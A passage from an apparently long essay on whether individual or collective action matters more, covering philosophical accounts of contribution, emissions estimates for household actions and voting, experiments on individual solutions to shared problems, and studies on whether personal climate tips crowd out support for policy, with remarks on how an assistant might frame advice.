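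Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, used a vending machine example to show why taking part is not enough. Two starving hikers need granola bars, which cost $4 each, and the machine gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has a quarter. Together the two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter still buys three. The person with the quarter can join in, but has no strong reason to, because the quarter would not help the hikers. In a separate case, where people can add water to a supply for a group of men, she considered the view that they should do so to express concern for the men. If that were the reason, holding up a supportive banner would do just as well.

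On this account, driving less and joining a march can both help while the outcome is open. Sinnott-Armstrong's contrast between them therefore no longer holds, but there is still a duty to press governments. An assistant can also say "this could help" about a march without pretending that one marcher will change the government's mind.

Nefsky's account of helping is less useful for choosing between individual and collective action. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) objected that it cannot explain why some contributions deserve more of a person's time than others. They proposed that the strength of a reason should be proportional to the expected benefit of acting on it, which in their view favours organising a union or getting out the vote in a tight election over arguing with hostile strangers on social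 media. A user with one free evening a week needs to compare options this way, which requires at least rough estimates of their expected benefits.

### Household actions and a vote

Ivanova and colleagues combined estimates from 53 studies to compare the emissions savings from 61 changes in consumption. They measured savings in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The average person's consumption causes 13.4 tonnes of these emissions a year in North America and 7.5 in Europe.

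In a 2021 paper in *One Earth*, Seth Wynes and two colleagues made a comparable estimate for voting, using the 2019 Canadian federal election. They estimated the difference in emissions between the two most likely results and divided it among voters, much as a carbon calculator divides an aircraft's emissions among its passengers (Wynes, *Want to make an impact on climate change?*, 2021). They divided it in two ways, according to Bloomberg's *Australia Voted for Climate Action. Here's How Elections Impact Carbon Cuts* (2022).

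| Action | Tonnes saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Living without a car | 2.0 a year | Median; estimates run from 0.6 to 3.6 |
| Skipping one long return flight | 1.7 | Median; estimates run from 0.7 to 4.5 |
| Buying renewable electricity | 1.6 a year | Median; estimates run from 0.3 to 2.5 |
| Eating a vegan diet | 0.8 to 0.9 a year | Median; estimates run from 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Wasting less food | 0.1 a year | Median |
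| Voting in Canada in 2019 | 6.7 per election | Savings divided among all voters |
| Voting for a winner in Canada in 2019 | 34.2 per election | Savings divided among winning voters in winning districts |

The household figures can mislead if an assistant quotes them without the ranges. Changing to an electric car saves 2.0 tonnes a year at the median, but the estimates run from a saving of 5.4 to an increase of 1.9, mostly because some grids burn far more coal than others. The figures also leave out what people do with any money they save. Somebody who sells a car and spends the proceeds on flights may not cut emissions at all. The differences between actions are still large enough to be useful, especially since people often misjudge them. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* (Goldwert, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that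 people tend to overrate recycling and underrate flights.

Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* reports that a vote in a recent Canadian election could be "more than 20 times as effective" as skipping a long flight. That ratio comes from dividing the 34.2 tonnes credited to a vote by the 1.7 tonnes saved by skipping a flight. Dividing the savings among all voters instead gives each one 6.7 tonnes, which lowers the ratio to about 4. Elections also come only every few years, and a voter who skips one long flight a year over a four-year term saves 6.8 tonnes, almost exactly as much as the average vote.

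These figures measure each voter's share of responsibility for a result, so "effective" is also the wrong word for them. Kagan had objected years earlier that if five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, this method credits each with five lives, even though none of them individually made any difference. Similarly, each person who voted for the winner gets a full share even when the candidate wins the district by 20,000 votes. The flight figure is a share too, so the comparison is at least consistent, but an airline adjusts its schedule repeatedly, while an election has one threshold and polls often show roughly how far away it is.

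A vote's expected effect is the stakes multiplied by the chance that it decides the election. Wynes put that chance at no better than about 1 in 10 million for residents of swing states in the 2020 American presidential election. If an election decided whether a country emitted 100 million tonnes more, a vote at those odds would save an expected 10 tonnes, about the emissions from six long flights. At odds of 1 in a billion, it would save 0.1 tonnes, about as much as wasting less food for a year. In Canada, a vote would change who governs only if it decided the district and the district decided the government.

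The amount of emissions at stake in an election is also uncertain. The 2019 estimate relied on the parties' platforms to predict what they would do, though Wynes and his colleagues allowed for the possibility that later elections would undo the policies. CCL Canada's *The Climate Impact of Your Vote* cites an analysis that put the gap between Liberal and Conservative plans at 100 million tonnes a year by 2030. But in 2025 a Liberal government ended the consumer carbon tax. For that year's election, CCL Canada's *Cool the Planet with Your Vote* divided 771 million tonnes over ten years among 5.7 million winning voters, which gives 135.4 tonnes each, four times the 2019 figure. CCL Canada campaigns for climate policy, and its calculation assumes the policy gap lasts the full decade.

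*A citizen footprint of your voting, investment & consumption choices* (2021), a German and British study by the 2° Investing Initiative, found that cutting consumption had a larger effect per person than voting, although voting had the largest potential because a successful party can change emissions for a whole country.

Wynes's more practical advice was to look for close races between candidates with very different climate policies, preferably races that get little attention. He contrasted these with Amy McGrath's Senate campaign, to which donors gave more than $80 million when she had a 4 percent chance of winning. Donations can be worthwhile by the same reasoning. Using a failed 2018 proposal for a carbon tax in Washington State, Wynes and his colleagues estimated that political donations could have cut emissions for about $7 a tonne, less than half the price of the cheapest carbon offsets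 they looked at.

There are no comparable figures for marching, striking or joining a campaign. Ivanova and colleagues deliberately left political action out of their review. The psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu, quoted by Stanford, said one could extrapolate from the voting estimate that all collective actions do far more than lifestyle changes, but that researchers still had to measure this. The extrapolation seems unsafe because a vote has a known date, a known rule for winning and a limited number of outcomes, while a march may change a law years later, alter who runs for office, or do nothing. Nobody knows how to divide the credit for a march's effects among those who came.

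It is easier to show that one person's contribution matters in a small group. Suppose a landlord will negotiate only if at least eight of twelve households sign a letter, and each of the other eleven households has a 50 percent chance of signing. The twelfth household's signature decides the matter if exactly seven of the others sign, and the chance of that is about 16 percent. Sinnott-Armstrong's and Budolfson's doubts have little force at these odds. So an assistant has a better case for telling a tenant in that household that one signature could matter than for telling a voter in a safe district that one ballot is worth twenty flights.

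### Integrity, collective duties and social connection

Even good estimates would not settle what a person owes. Someone who could cut their emissions by 2 tonnes a year by selling their car may not be obliged to sell it. Marion Hourdequin, Elizabeth Cripps and Iris Marion Young each offered an account of responsibility that doesn't require one person's emissions to have caused an identifiable harm.

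Hourdequin argued in a 2010 article on climate and individual obligation that a person with integrity tries to make their commitments fit together, so someone who campaigns for lower emissions has a reason to avoid needless emissions at home. Drawing partly on Confucian ethics, she also argued that people shape one another's conduct rather than choosing in isolation, so a personal change can encourage collective change.

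Nefsky's objection to purely expressive reasons is a problem for the appeal to integrity. If a Sunday drive did nothing to the climate, it's unclear why it would conflict with a commitment to protect the climate. Integrity seems to add weight to reasons that already exist, such as a small expected harm or a chance of influencing the neighbours. Integrity can still matter a good deal to users who are already committed to protecting the climate. An assistant could honestly tell such a user that flying less would bring their life closer to what they campaign for, without exaggerating the emissions saved. It could not use integrity to tell an indifferent user to stop flying.

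In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), Cripps distinguished three kinds of duty a person might have when there is no adequate collective effort. A mimicking duty is to do what a fair collective scheme would require, such as cutting one's own emissions to a fair share. A direct duty is to reduce climate harm or help its victims oneself. A promotional duty is to help bring about the missing collective effort. Cripps argued that promotional duties generally come first.

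This comes close to Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion but starts from what people could achieve together, so it doesn't need the claim that a single drive is harmless. It implies that an answer to the climate question that contains only household measures omits the most important part. Household measures may still be necessary, because a campaigner known for flying every weekend may persuade fewer people, and flying less would then be part of promoting collective action. Cripps's ranking also leaves the user to find out which ways of promoting collective action are likely to work, and nobody has good numbers for most of them.

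Young's social connection model, set out in a 2006 article and in her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), fits rent at least as well as climate. One of her examples is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when the building changes hands. She can't find one she can afford near her job, so she settles for a small flat about forty-five minutes' drive away. She has spent her savings on a car, so she can't pay the deposit of three months' rent. Nobody she deals with breaks the law or treats her especially badly. Ordinary decisions by landlords, developers, employers, officials and other tenants together leave her facing homelessness.

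Courts and people assigning everyday blame usually look for a guilty party whose conduct caused the harm, an approach Young called a liability model. *Individual Obligations, Climate Change, and Shared Responsibility* similarly argues that the debate over Sinnott-Armstrong's driver applies an ordinary causal idea of obligation to a problem it doesn't fit. On Young's own model, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by joining with others. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together with others.

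Bearing this responsibility does not make people guilty, although others can criticise them for doing nothing. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum thought this too lenient. She argued that if someone ignored a responsibility last year, it is hard to see why they should not be to blame for that now.

Under Young's model, an assistant could tell the tenant facing a 15 percent increase that the rise may be part of a wider problem and that neighbours could act on it together, without first proving that the landlord is to blame. The tenant would have some responsibility too, because victims have the greatest interest in change, but people with more power would have more. A short message about rent gives an assistant little basis for telling a tenant how much responsibility they have, and a tenant on an insecure lease could lose the flat by being the first to complain.

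Budolfson defended the familiar idea that nobody has to make a sacrifice they know to be futile. The tenant seldom knows that organising would be futile, and can sometimes make the sacrifice smaller before finding out. For instance, an assistant could help draft a letter that goes to the landlord only after eight households have signed.

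## What people do when they can solve a shared problem alone

A tenant who doubts that the neighbours will sign a letter can move out instead. The standard public goods game has no such option, since players who hold back still depend on what the others give. But many real problems let people pay for their own solution, such as a private school or a security guard. An individual solution is a costly way to protect oneself from a problem that the group could solve together for less.

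Many personal actions are not individual solutions in this sense. Flying less, for example, adds a little to the shared effort but leaves the person as exposed to the heat as before. Air conditioning is an individual solution because it protects a household from a hotter climate without helping the neighbours. Moving to a cheaper flat and learning to manage stress are more like air conditioning, so experiments on individual solutions apply more to the requests on rent and workload than to most lists of climate tips.

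### One dam or many

*Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) describes a village that expects a flood. The villagers can build one dam for everybody, or each can build a dam around their own house, which may cost more but doesn't depend on anyone else.

In the laboratory version, 160 participants at Leiden University played in groups of four. Each player received 10 points in each of ten rounds, 100 in all, and divided them among a shared pool, an individual pool and savings. If the shared pool held at least 160 points at the end, all four players kept their savings. Players whose individual pool reached its own target also kept their savings, even if the others did not. Players lost everything if the group missed the shared target and they missed their individual one. An equal share of the shared target was 40 points per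 player, while the individual target was 80, 70, 60, 50 or 40. Every group played the game once with each individual target, and after each round players saw how everyone had divided their points. A hundred points were worth €8.

When solving the shared problem alone cost 80 points, 80 percent of players solved it together, even though nothing enforced cooperation. When it cost 40 points, 99 percent solved it alone. At 40 points, the joint solution saved no one anything, so the 99 percent figure does not show a failure to cooperate.

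Between these extremes, people gave up money to go alone. On average, groups turned to the joint solution only when going alone cost about 70 percent more than a fair share, or about 68 points compared with 40. When going alone cost 80 points, 15 percent of players still pursued it.

Groups wasted the most at intermediate costs, where they often split between going alone and cooperating. Suppose two players each spend 60 to go alone, while the other two each pay 40 into the shared pool. The pool reaches only 80, half of what it needs, so the two who paid into it end with nothing. The two who went alone keep 40 each. The group ends with 80 points, when it could have had 240 if everyone had cooperated or 160 if everyone had gone alone.

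### How sure a player has to be

With an individual cost of 60, a player who goes alone ends with 40 points for certain. A player who pays a fair share ends with 60 if the others put in the remaining 120, and with nothing if they don't. Let $p$ be the probability that the others do. Paying the share is the better bet on average when $60p > 40$, so when $p$ is above 2/3. For any individual cost $c$, the condition is

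$$p > \frac{100-c}{60}.$$

| Cost of going alone | Points left after going alone | Paying a fair share is the better bet if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1/3 |
| 70 | 30 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 40 | 2/3 |
| 50 | 50 | 5/6 |
| 40 | 60 | 1 (so never) |

Groups typically switched at 68 points, where the threshold is about 53 percent. So they behaved roughly as if their members thought the others slightly more likely than not to join. Ordinary doubt about the others would be enough to explain the 70 percent premium, as would caution about losing everything, so the premium doesn't have to mean that people dislike depending on others.

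This calculation assumes a single choice, but the players chose ten times and could watch one another. When going alone took 60 points, a player could put 4 points into the shared pool in the first round, see whether the others did the same, and go alone if they didn't, ending with 36 points instead of 40. If one round fully revealed what the others intended, trying would be worthwhile whenever $60p + 36(1-p) > 40$, or $p > 1/6$. One round reveals much less than that, but people can often find out a little before deciding without giving up much. A tenant, for example, can spend an evening asking the neighbours and still look for a cheaper flat next week.

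Knowing what others will do matters more here than in the standard game, where a selfish player gives nothing whatever the others do. If a player knows that the other three will put in a total of exactly 120 points, even a selfish player would pay the last 40, as long as going alone costs more than 40. Everyone paying is then a stable outcome, and so is everyone going alone. The players' problem is partly one of coordination, like that of the two friends who went to different cathedrals.

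Gross and De Dreu could not separate the players' motives, because the individual solution was safe and the joint one was risky. But they did test whether selfishness explained the choice, by having players make six decisions after the game about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. The more generous players had put slightly more into the shared pool (a correlation of 0.17), but generosity did not correlate with what players put into their individual pools. With 160 people, the study could have missed a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one. Players who had paid less than their share when the individual solution was expensive were also no more likely than the others to switch to it as it became cheaper. A user who asks an assistant for an individual solution may therefore be acting out of doubt that anyone else will help, rather than selfishness.

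### When only some can afford to leave

Gross and De Dreu gave every player the same resources, but some tenants can afford to move and others can't. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) compared equal and unequal groups, using 200 participants in 50 groups with a shared target of 180 points. In half the groups, every player had 90 points a round, and in the other half, two players had 120 and two had 60. Each round was a separate problem, and some rounds had no individual solution, so the researchers could directly test whether having one reduces cooperation.

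When no individual solution was available, groups solved the problem together 78 percent of the time. That rate fell steadily as individual solutions were introduced and became cheaper. When an individual solution cost 45, none of the equal groups reached the joint target, and 93 percent of players chose the individual solution. This result is less bad than it sounds, because a fair share of the joint solution also cost 45.

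Individual solutions costing 65 or 75 points did more damage in the unequal groups, because players with 120 points could afford them and players with 60 couldn't. The richer players often put nothing into the shared pool. The poorer players gave a larger share of what they had than anyone else, yet most often lost everything. When they gave less, the richer players tended to withdraw, and the poorer players then gave more. Gross and colleagues suggested that the richer players were using the individual solution partly to coerce the others.

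Suppose everyone in such a group agrees to pay half of what they have, so the richer players pay 60 points each and the poorer players 30. If going alone costs 65, a richer player ends with 60 by joining a successful effort and 55 by leaving. Joining leaves the richer player better off on average only if the effort has at least a 92 percent chance of success. If everyone pays 45 instead, the richer player ends with 75 and the required chance of success falls to 73 percent, but each poorer player has only 15 points left. Asking better-off people to pay more may be fair, but it gives them more reason to leave.

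Generosity mattered more here than in the 2019 experiment. Richer players who scored higher on the same test of concern for others contributed more to the shared pool, and the poorer players in their groups earned more as a result. A likely explanation is that a richer player who left was now often abandoning someone who couldn't leave.

Gross and colleagues also asked 61 outsiders, who had nothing to gain, to divide the groups' points. The outsiders chose joint solutions more often than the groups had, and their choices would have narrowed the wealth gap. Fifty-one percent of the poorer players voted to hand the decision to an outsider, compared with 37 percent of the richer ones.

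Groups were more willing to restrict themselves by changing the rules. *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality* (Gross and Böhm, 2020) reports two experiments in which groups could vote to abolish individual solutions. They overwhelmingly did so, and cooperation rose and inequality fell. Support was weaker when individual solutions were more affordable, so a group may find it hardest to abolish them when most of its members can afford them.

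Compulsory contributions are a more realistic remedy than banning individual solutions. Few tenants, for example, would vote for a ban on moving house. Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, pointed out that taxes already make people pay for many public services even if they use private ones. A parent who pays for a private school still helps to fund the state school, but may care less about how good it is.

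### The same game in 34 countries

The Leiden studies relied on students in the Netherlands. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar game with 7,504 students. Two players in each group had 120 points and two had 80. The joint solution cost 160 points per group, and the individual solution cost 60 per player. A group would have kept 240 points if it had used only the joint solution, and 160 if every player had used the individual one. The average group kept about 86.

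The groups did much worse than they would have if all four players had ignored one another. Many paid for both solutions. About 61 percent of groups reached the joint target, but in four out of five of those, at least one player also bought individual protection. Groups kept about 167 points when nobody bought individual protection, 54 when three players did, and 76 when all four did.

In every country, richer players bought individual protection more often than poorer ones, at overall rates of 62 and 32 percent. Nearly 16 percent of the poorer players ended with no protection of either kind, compared with about 6 percent of the richer ones. Malthouse and colleagues had some players earn their larger endowment by adding up numbers quickly and others win it in a lottery, but the source of the money made no detectable difference to how they used it.

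The sample is large and varied enough that these results are unlikely to be specific to the Dutch. But every group had an individual solution available, so the study can't show how much better groups would have done without one. The comparison of groups with more and fewer buyers is also ambiguous, since players may have bought the individual solution because they could see the joint effort failing. As in the Honduran villages, early contributions predicted success, but it is unclear whether they caused it. Each extra point a group put into the shared pool in the first round went with 11 percent higher odds of reaching the target, though groups that started generously may also have contained more people who would have cooperated anyway.

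### Talking and punishing

If people act alone because they doubt the others, letting them talk should help. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who could talk to the group cooperated more than about 84 percent of the players who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. It was also stronger in larger groups, which suggests that Olson's argument may not rule out cooperation among more than a handful of people.

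Talking lets people make promises. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) challenged the common assumption that people can't make credible commitments without an outside authority to enforce them. According to *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, this experiment and others found promises and verbal agreements more effective than punishment or threats.

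Talking also helps people judge who is likely to cooperate. *Social gaze dynamics in teams* (2026) describes research that attributed 73 percent of the benefit of communication to players making this judgement from words and behaviour. If that is right, talking to neighbours on the stairs will probably help the tenant more than putting a note drafted by an assistant under their doors. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of the research, reports that effective communication makes people aware of the problem, identifies possible solutions and gets them to agree on one. An assistant that only says "Talk to your neighbours" leaves the user to do all of that, so a good answer might suggest a specific proposal to put to the neighbours.

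The evidence on punishment is less encouraging. Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiments kept contributions high by fining free riders, but they could not solve the problem alone. Gross and De Dreu, in their second experiment, let players spend 1 point after each round to take 3 points from another player. Groups then solved the problem together more often, but total welfare fell. Players who gave more than their share mostly punished those who solved the problem alone, and those players punished them back. The generous players had some reason to punish them rather than free riders, because free riders had put more into the shared pool. Free riding did not decline.

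Punishment can lower a group's earnings even when nobody can solve the problem alone. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the public goods game on 7,100 people. In the main set of games, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had. But group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what the group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. Across versions, the effect on earnings ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain.

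Whether players could talk was more than three times as useful for predicting this effect as any other feature of the game, and talking made punishment work better. How much damage a punishment did for its price hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of new games. Each group's average prediction was barely better than guessing the same number every time, and none of the 553 people did better than a simple statistical model. An assistant should probably be modest about predicting whether pressure on reluctant colleagues will work.

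Trust seems to matter as well. Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies from 18 societies and found that punishment increased cooperation more where trust was high. *Institutions and cooperation*, which covers six decades of experiments, found that communication and sanctions (rewards as well as punishments) increased cooperation more than the other features it examined. Higher cooperation is compatible with the losses Alsobay and colleagues measured, because people can cooperate more and still end up poorer after paying for the fines.

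### From four students to a block of flats

When everyone must pay, a larger group is more likely to fail. In a group of four, if each of the other three players is independently 90 percent likely to pay, all three will pay about 73 percent of the time. That is just enough to make joining worthwhile when going alone costs 60. With 39 equally reliable others, the chance that all of them pay is under 2 percent. Real campaigns avoid some of this difficulty because they don't need everyone. For example, a landlord might negotiate once eight of twelve households sign.

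The games also made individual solutions unrealistically safe. A player who paid for one always got protection, but a stress course may not help a nurse, and a tenant who moves to avoid a rent increase can face another one. If going alone at a cost of 60 works only three times in four, its average return falls from 40 points to 30, and the threshold for joining the others falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The games also made the losses from a failed joint solution unrealistically large. Tenants whose joint letter achieves nothing have usually lost some time but not their savings, unless the landlord retaliates.

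The players in these games were mostly students, and they faced an abstract problem without advice. A tenant who consults an assistant gets a suggestion before deciding. Neighbours who consult the same assistant may get the same suggestion, which would change the odds for all of them.

Any point a player put into the pool for an individual solution was also unavailable for the joint one. Time and money are also limited, but an individual solution may help a joint effort. A nurse who sleeps better, for example, may have more energy to campaign about staffing.

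## Whether attention to personal action crowds out support for policy

Somebody can insulate the loft and still want a carbon tax, because support for a policy isn't limited in the way that points were in the self-reliance games. But if attention to individual measures weakens support for systemic ones, as *The i-frame and the s-frame* argues, an assistant could do harm even by giving sound tips.

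Crowding out occurs when attention to personal or minor measures reduces support for collective action or systemic remedies. Measuring it requires a baseline. Suppose 60 percent of people who have just read about insulation support a carbon tax, compared with 70 percent of people who have just read about carbon taxes. The insulation text may have lowered support, or the tax text may have raised it. To tell which happened, researchers would need a comparison group that read neither text.

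The effect of a message also differs from the effect of acting on it. Köbrich León, Picard and Schobin (2024), in *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, separated the two roughly like this:

$$\text{total spillover} = a \times b + c$$

Here $a$ is how much the message changes the behaviour it recommends, $b$ is how much doing that behaviour changes a second one, and $c$ is the message's direct effect on the second one. Suppose a message gets 10 more people in 100 to eat a vegetarian meal, and eating it makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to sign a climate petition. That adds 2 signatures per 100 people. If the message itself also makes everyone 5 percentage points less likely to sign, the net effect is 3 fewer signatures per 100 people. An assistant's tips could therefore affect the political behaviour of users who don't follow them.

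### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why crowding out might happen. One is false hope, where a cheap measure seems able to solve the problem, so a painful one looks unnecessary. Another is that people may feel households have already made enough progress. A third is moral licence, where people allow themselves to do less after doing something good. Finally, thinking about personal measures may leave people little attention for policy. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) called this an "attentional opportunity cost" in *Costly Distractions*.

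An assistant would need to address each explanation for crowding out differently. False hope and the sense of progress should weaken when people learn how little a measure achieves. Limited attention should matter less if the answer also mentions the policy. Moral licence requires doing a good deed, or at least remembering one, so reading tips alone shouldn't produce it. The evidence for moral licence is also the weakest, since several studies have questioned whether the effect replicates, as Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021) noted in *More green than gray*.

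### A nudge beside a carbon tax

The best evidence for false hope comes from six American experiments published in 2019. In the first, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. Half could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a tonne or do nothing. The other half could also introduce a nudge that put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. This group could choose both measures, so liking the nudge was no reason to reject the tax. Yet only 55 percent of them supported the tax, compared with 70 percent of those who weren't offered the nudge.

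A repeat with 800 people found a drop of about 8 points, which could have been due to chance. In the later experiments, the green energy nudge lowered support for the tax by 9 to 19 points. It also lowered support among alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Their support for the tax was 76 percent when they considered it first and 59 percent when they considered the nudge first.

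Several details favour false hope over the other explanations. Participants read about both measures, so they had not overlooked the tax. Many chose between the measures in a single step, so they had no earlier good deed that could make them feel free to reject the tax. The green energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent in one experiment, but a nudge towards retirement saving left it at 44 percent. Participants also generally rated the green nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although it would reduce emissions far less. False hope can't be the whole explanation, though, because even participants who knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to choose it when the green nudge was also available.

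The last experiment tested a correction. Among participants who considered the tax first, 70 percent supported it, compared with 60 percent of those who considered the nudge first. Another group read about the nudge first but was also told that its total effect was small and that most emissions came from other sources. In that group, 72 percent supported the tax. The correction hardly affected support for the nudge, which was 82 percent without the correction and 79 percent with it.

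This is the main evidence that stating the size of effects removes crowding out, but it is weaker than it looks. Each group had fewer than 200 people, so the true recovery could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 points. The correction may also have made the tax more attractive in its own right, by reminding people how much of the problem remained. The study couldn't test this because no group read the correction without the nudge. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) cites a similar result for geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate. Learning about geoengineering might reduce support for cutting emissions, but telling people that it can't solve climate change alone reduces or eliminates this effect.

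### Reminders, tips and rankings

A green energy default is a small government policy, whereas an assistant's tips are things the user would do. Seth Werfel studied something closer to such tips in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). Japanese participants who completed an energy-saving checklist became less supportive of higher carbon taxes, according to Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (2025). The effect was strongest among people who thought voluntary savings were making enough progress towards climate goals.

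Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* described this as a finding about people who save energy at home. But the checklist changed what people were thinking about, not what they had already done. People who save energy may usually support carbon taxes more than most people do, but slightly less than usual just after thinking about the energy they save.

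A New Zealand experiment, reported in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), used a message even more like an assistant's tips. The 1,846 respondents owned small rural properties called lifestyle blocks. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, some of them first read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste. Reading this lowered support for climate policy in agriculture, and was more likely to lower support for that than for biodiversity policy.

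This fits the result with the retirement nudge, since in both cases the measure competed mainly with policies on the same problem. Raimi drew a seemingly opposite lesson, that crowding out is less likely when the behaviour and the policy are similar. In one study Raimi cited, promoting plastic recycling to students lowered their support for a campus nature-preserve fund. Both lessons could be right, because a measure might compete with a policy when people see the two as alternative solutions to one problem, but build support for it when they see the two as parts of one effort. For example, someone who buys an efficient car can easily also want efficiency standards for all cars.

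Hagmann and colleagues, including Chater and Loewenstein, tested the attention explanation in two experiments with 1,800 people, covering climate change, retirement saving and public health. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others about taxes and mandates. The first group was more likely to propose more such policies, to hold individuals responsible, and to donate to an organisation that educates individuals rather than one that seeks systemic reform.

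That comparison doesn't show whether the campaigns lowered interest in reform or the taxes and mandates raised it. This is a serious gap for a theory of crowding out. It matters less for deciding what an assistant should suggest, because the assistant has to suggest something and the choice depends on how its possible answers differ.

Goldwert and colleagues came closest to testing a typical answer to "What can I do about climate change?" In their 2025 experiment, 3,895 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how far they could commit to 21 personal actions and five collective ones. The collective actions were voting for pro-climate candidates, joining a march, leaving a bank that invests in fossil fuels, donating to an environmental group, and promoting climate action at work. One group then saw the personal actions ranked by the emissions they save, another guessed each action's rank before seeing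 it, and a control group read an extract from *Great Expectations*.

People who saw the rankings shifted their commitments towards more effective personal actions, but this overall shift was no longer detectable a week later. Their commitments to collective action fell by 2.1 points, or 2.7 if they had guessed first. Those commitments also fell by 0.9 points among people who read Dickens, so the rankings account for a drop of 1.2 to 1.8 points.

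Goldwert and colleagues left collective actions out of the rankings because they could not find solid estimates of the emissions such actions save. Participants may have concluded that these actions mattered less. An assistant could lead users to the same conclusion if it lists the tons of emissions saved by each personal action but gives no figure for voting.

The paper also reports that participants came to see collective action as less effective, and that this partly explains the lower commitments. The figures behind this explanation are doubtful. The reported changes in perceived effectiveness (−2.09, −2.64 and −0.88) are almost identical to the changes in commitment (−2.09, −2.65 and −0.88), but participants rated effectiveness only once, at the end, so no change could be calculated. The test behind the main result also implies more than 51,000 observations, whereas 3,895 people rating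 five actions can provide at most 19,475. The drop in commitments is probably real, because the difference from the control group is large enough to hold up under a more cautious count of observations, but the explanation for it needs a new test.

### What the null results can rule out

Ghasemi and colleagues tested for crowding out in two experiments and found none. In the first, 303 Iranian and 308 Australian students rated the effectiveness of ten climate measures. Depending on the group, eight, five or two of these were individual measures and the rest systemic. In the second, 624 members of the Australian public rated eight individual energy measures, rated eight systemic ones, or took a science quiz. The task people were given had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies, how much systemic change they thought necessary, or how much responsibility they assigned to government.

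These experiments had suitable control groups but were not very large. The second experiment had about 200 people in each group, so it would usually have detected an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the average in the carbon tax experiments. It would have missed an effect of 0.1 about five times in six. The null results are therefore evidence against large crowding out in Australia, but they are compatible with a drop as small as the one Goldwert and colleagues found.

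The experiments also asked people to do different things.

| Experiment | What people saw or did | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, 2019 | Could also choose a green energy nudge, or considered it first | Tax alone, or tax first | Choosing the tax | 8 to 19 points lower |
| Hagmann and colleagues | Learned about individual policies | Learning about systemic policies | Responsibility, choice of charity | Shift towards individuals |
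| Goldwert and colleagues, 2025 | Saw rankings of personal actions | A novel extract | Commitment to collective action | 1.2 to 1.8 points lower out of 100 |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Rated individual measures | Systemic measures, a mix or a quiz | Rated support for policies | No detectable difference |
| Köbrich León and colleagues | Did a volunteer task | Not doing it | Signing a real petition | No detectable difference |

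Participants in the carbon tax experiments decided on one unpopular measure, with a painless alternative beside it. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate a range of policies, including investment in public transport, which few would experience as a sacrifice. If crowding out happens mainly when people want to avoid a sacrifice, it should appear more in the carbon tax experiments. Ghasemi and colleagues suggested two other explanations. First, Hagmann and colleagues had asked participants to propose their own policies, which may have prompted them to repeat the kind they had just read about. Second, Australians and Iranians may be less inclined than Americans or Japanese to see the two kinds of measure as rivals.

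The explanation based on cost has some support. Sparkman, Attari and Weber found in *Moderating spillover* (2021) that reflecting on sustainable behaviour rarely harms support for policy, and that one condition for harm was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. But one of the carbon tax experiments gave half its participants a description of the tax that stressed higher prices for heating and transport. This made the tax much less popular, yet the nudge lowered support by about 8 points with either description.

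Sparkman and his colleagues also found that recalling past environmental actions at first reduced people's support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when people considered how those actions fitted their values. An assistant might therefore weaken a user's support for such a policy by saying "you already cycle to work, so you've done your part", and strengthen it by saying "you cycle to work because you care about this".

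Other evidence against crowding out comes from people's existing habits. Ghasemi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lacroix and others, in which people who took personal measures were no less supportive of policies or collective action. They also cite work by Carrico and others, in which people who ate less red meat for environmental reasons were as likely as others to donate to an environmental group and became more concerned about the climate. Where such findings are only correlations, they are weak evidence. People who care about the climate tend both to fly less and to vote for climate policies, so these behaviors would be correlated even if tips on personal action slightly reduced support for policy.

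Ghasemi and colleagues found mixed correlations among the Australian public. People who reported encountering more individual measures in daily life supported climate policy slightly less, but they were also less likely to think that individual measures could replace systemic ones.

### Intentions and behaviour

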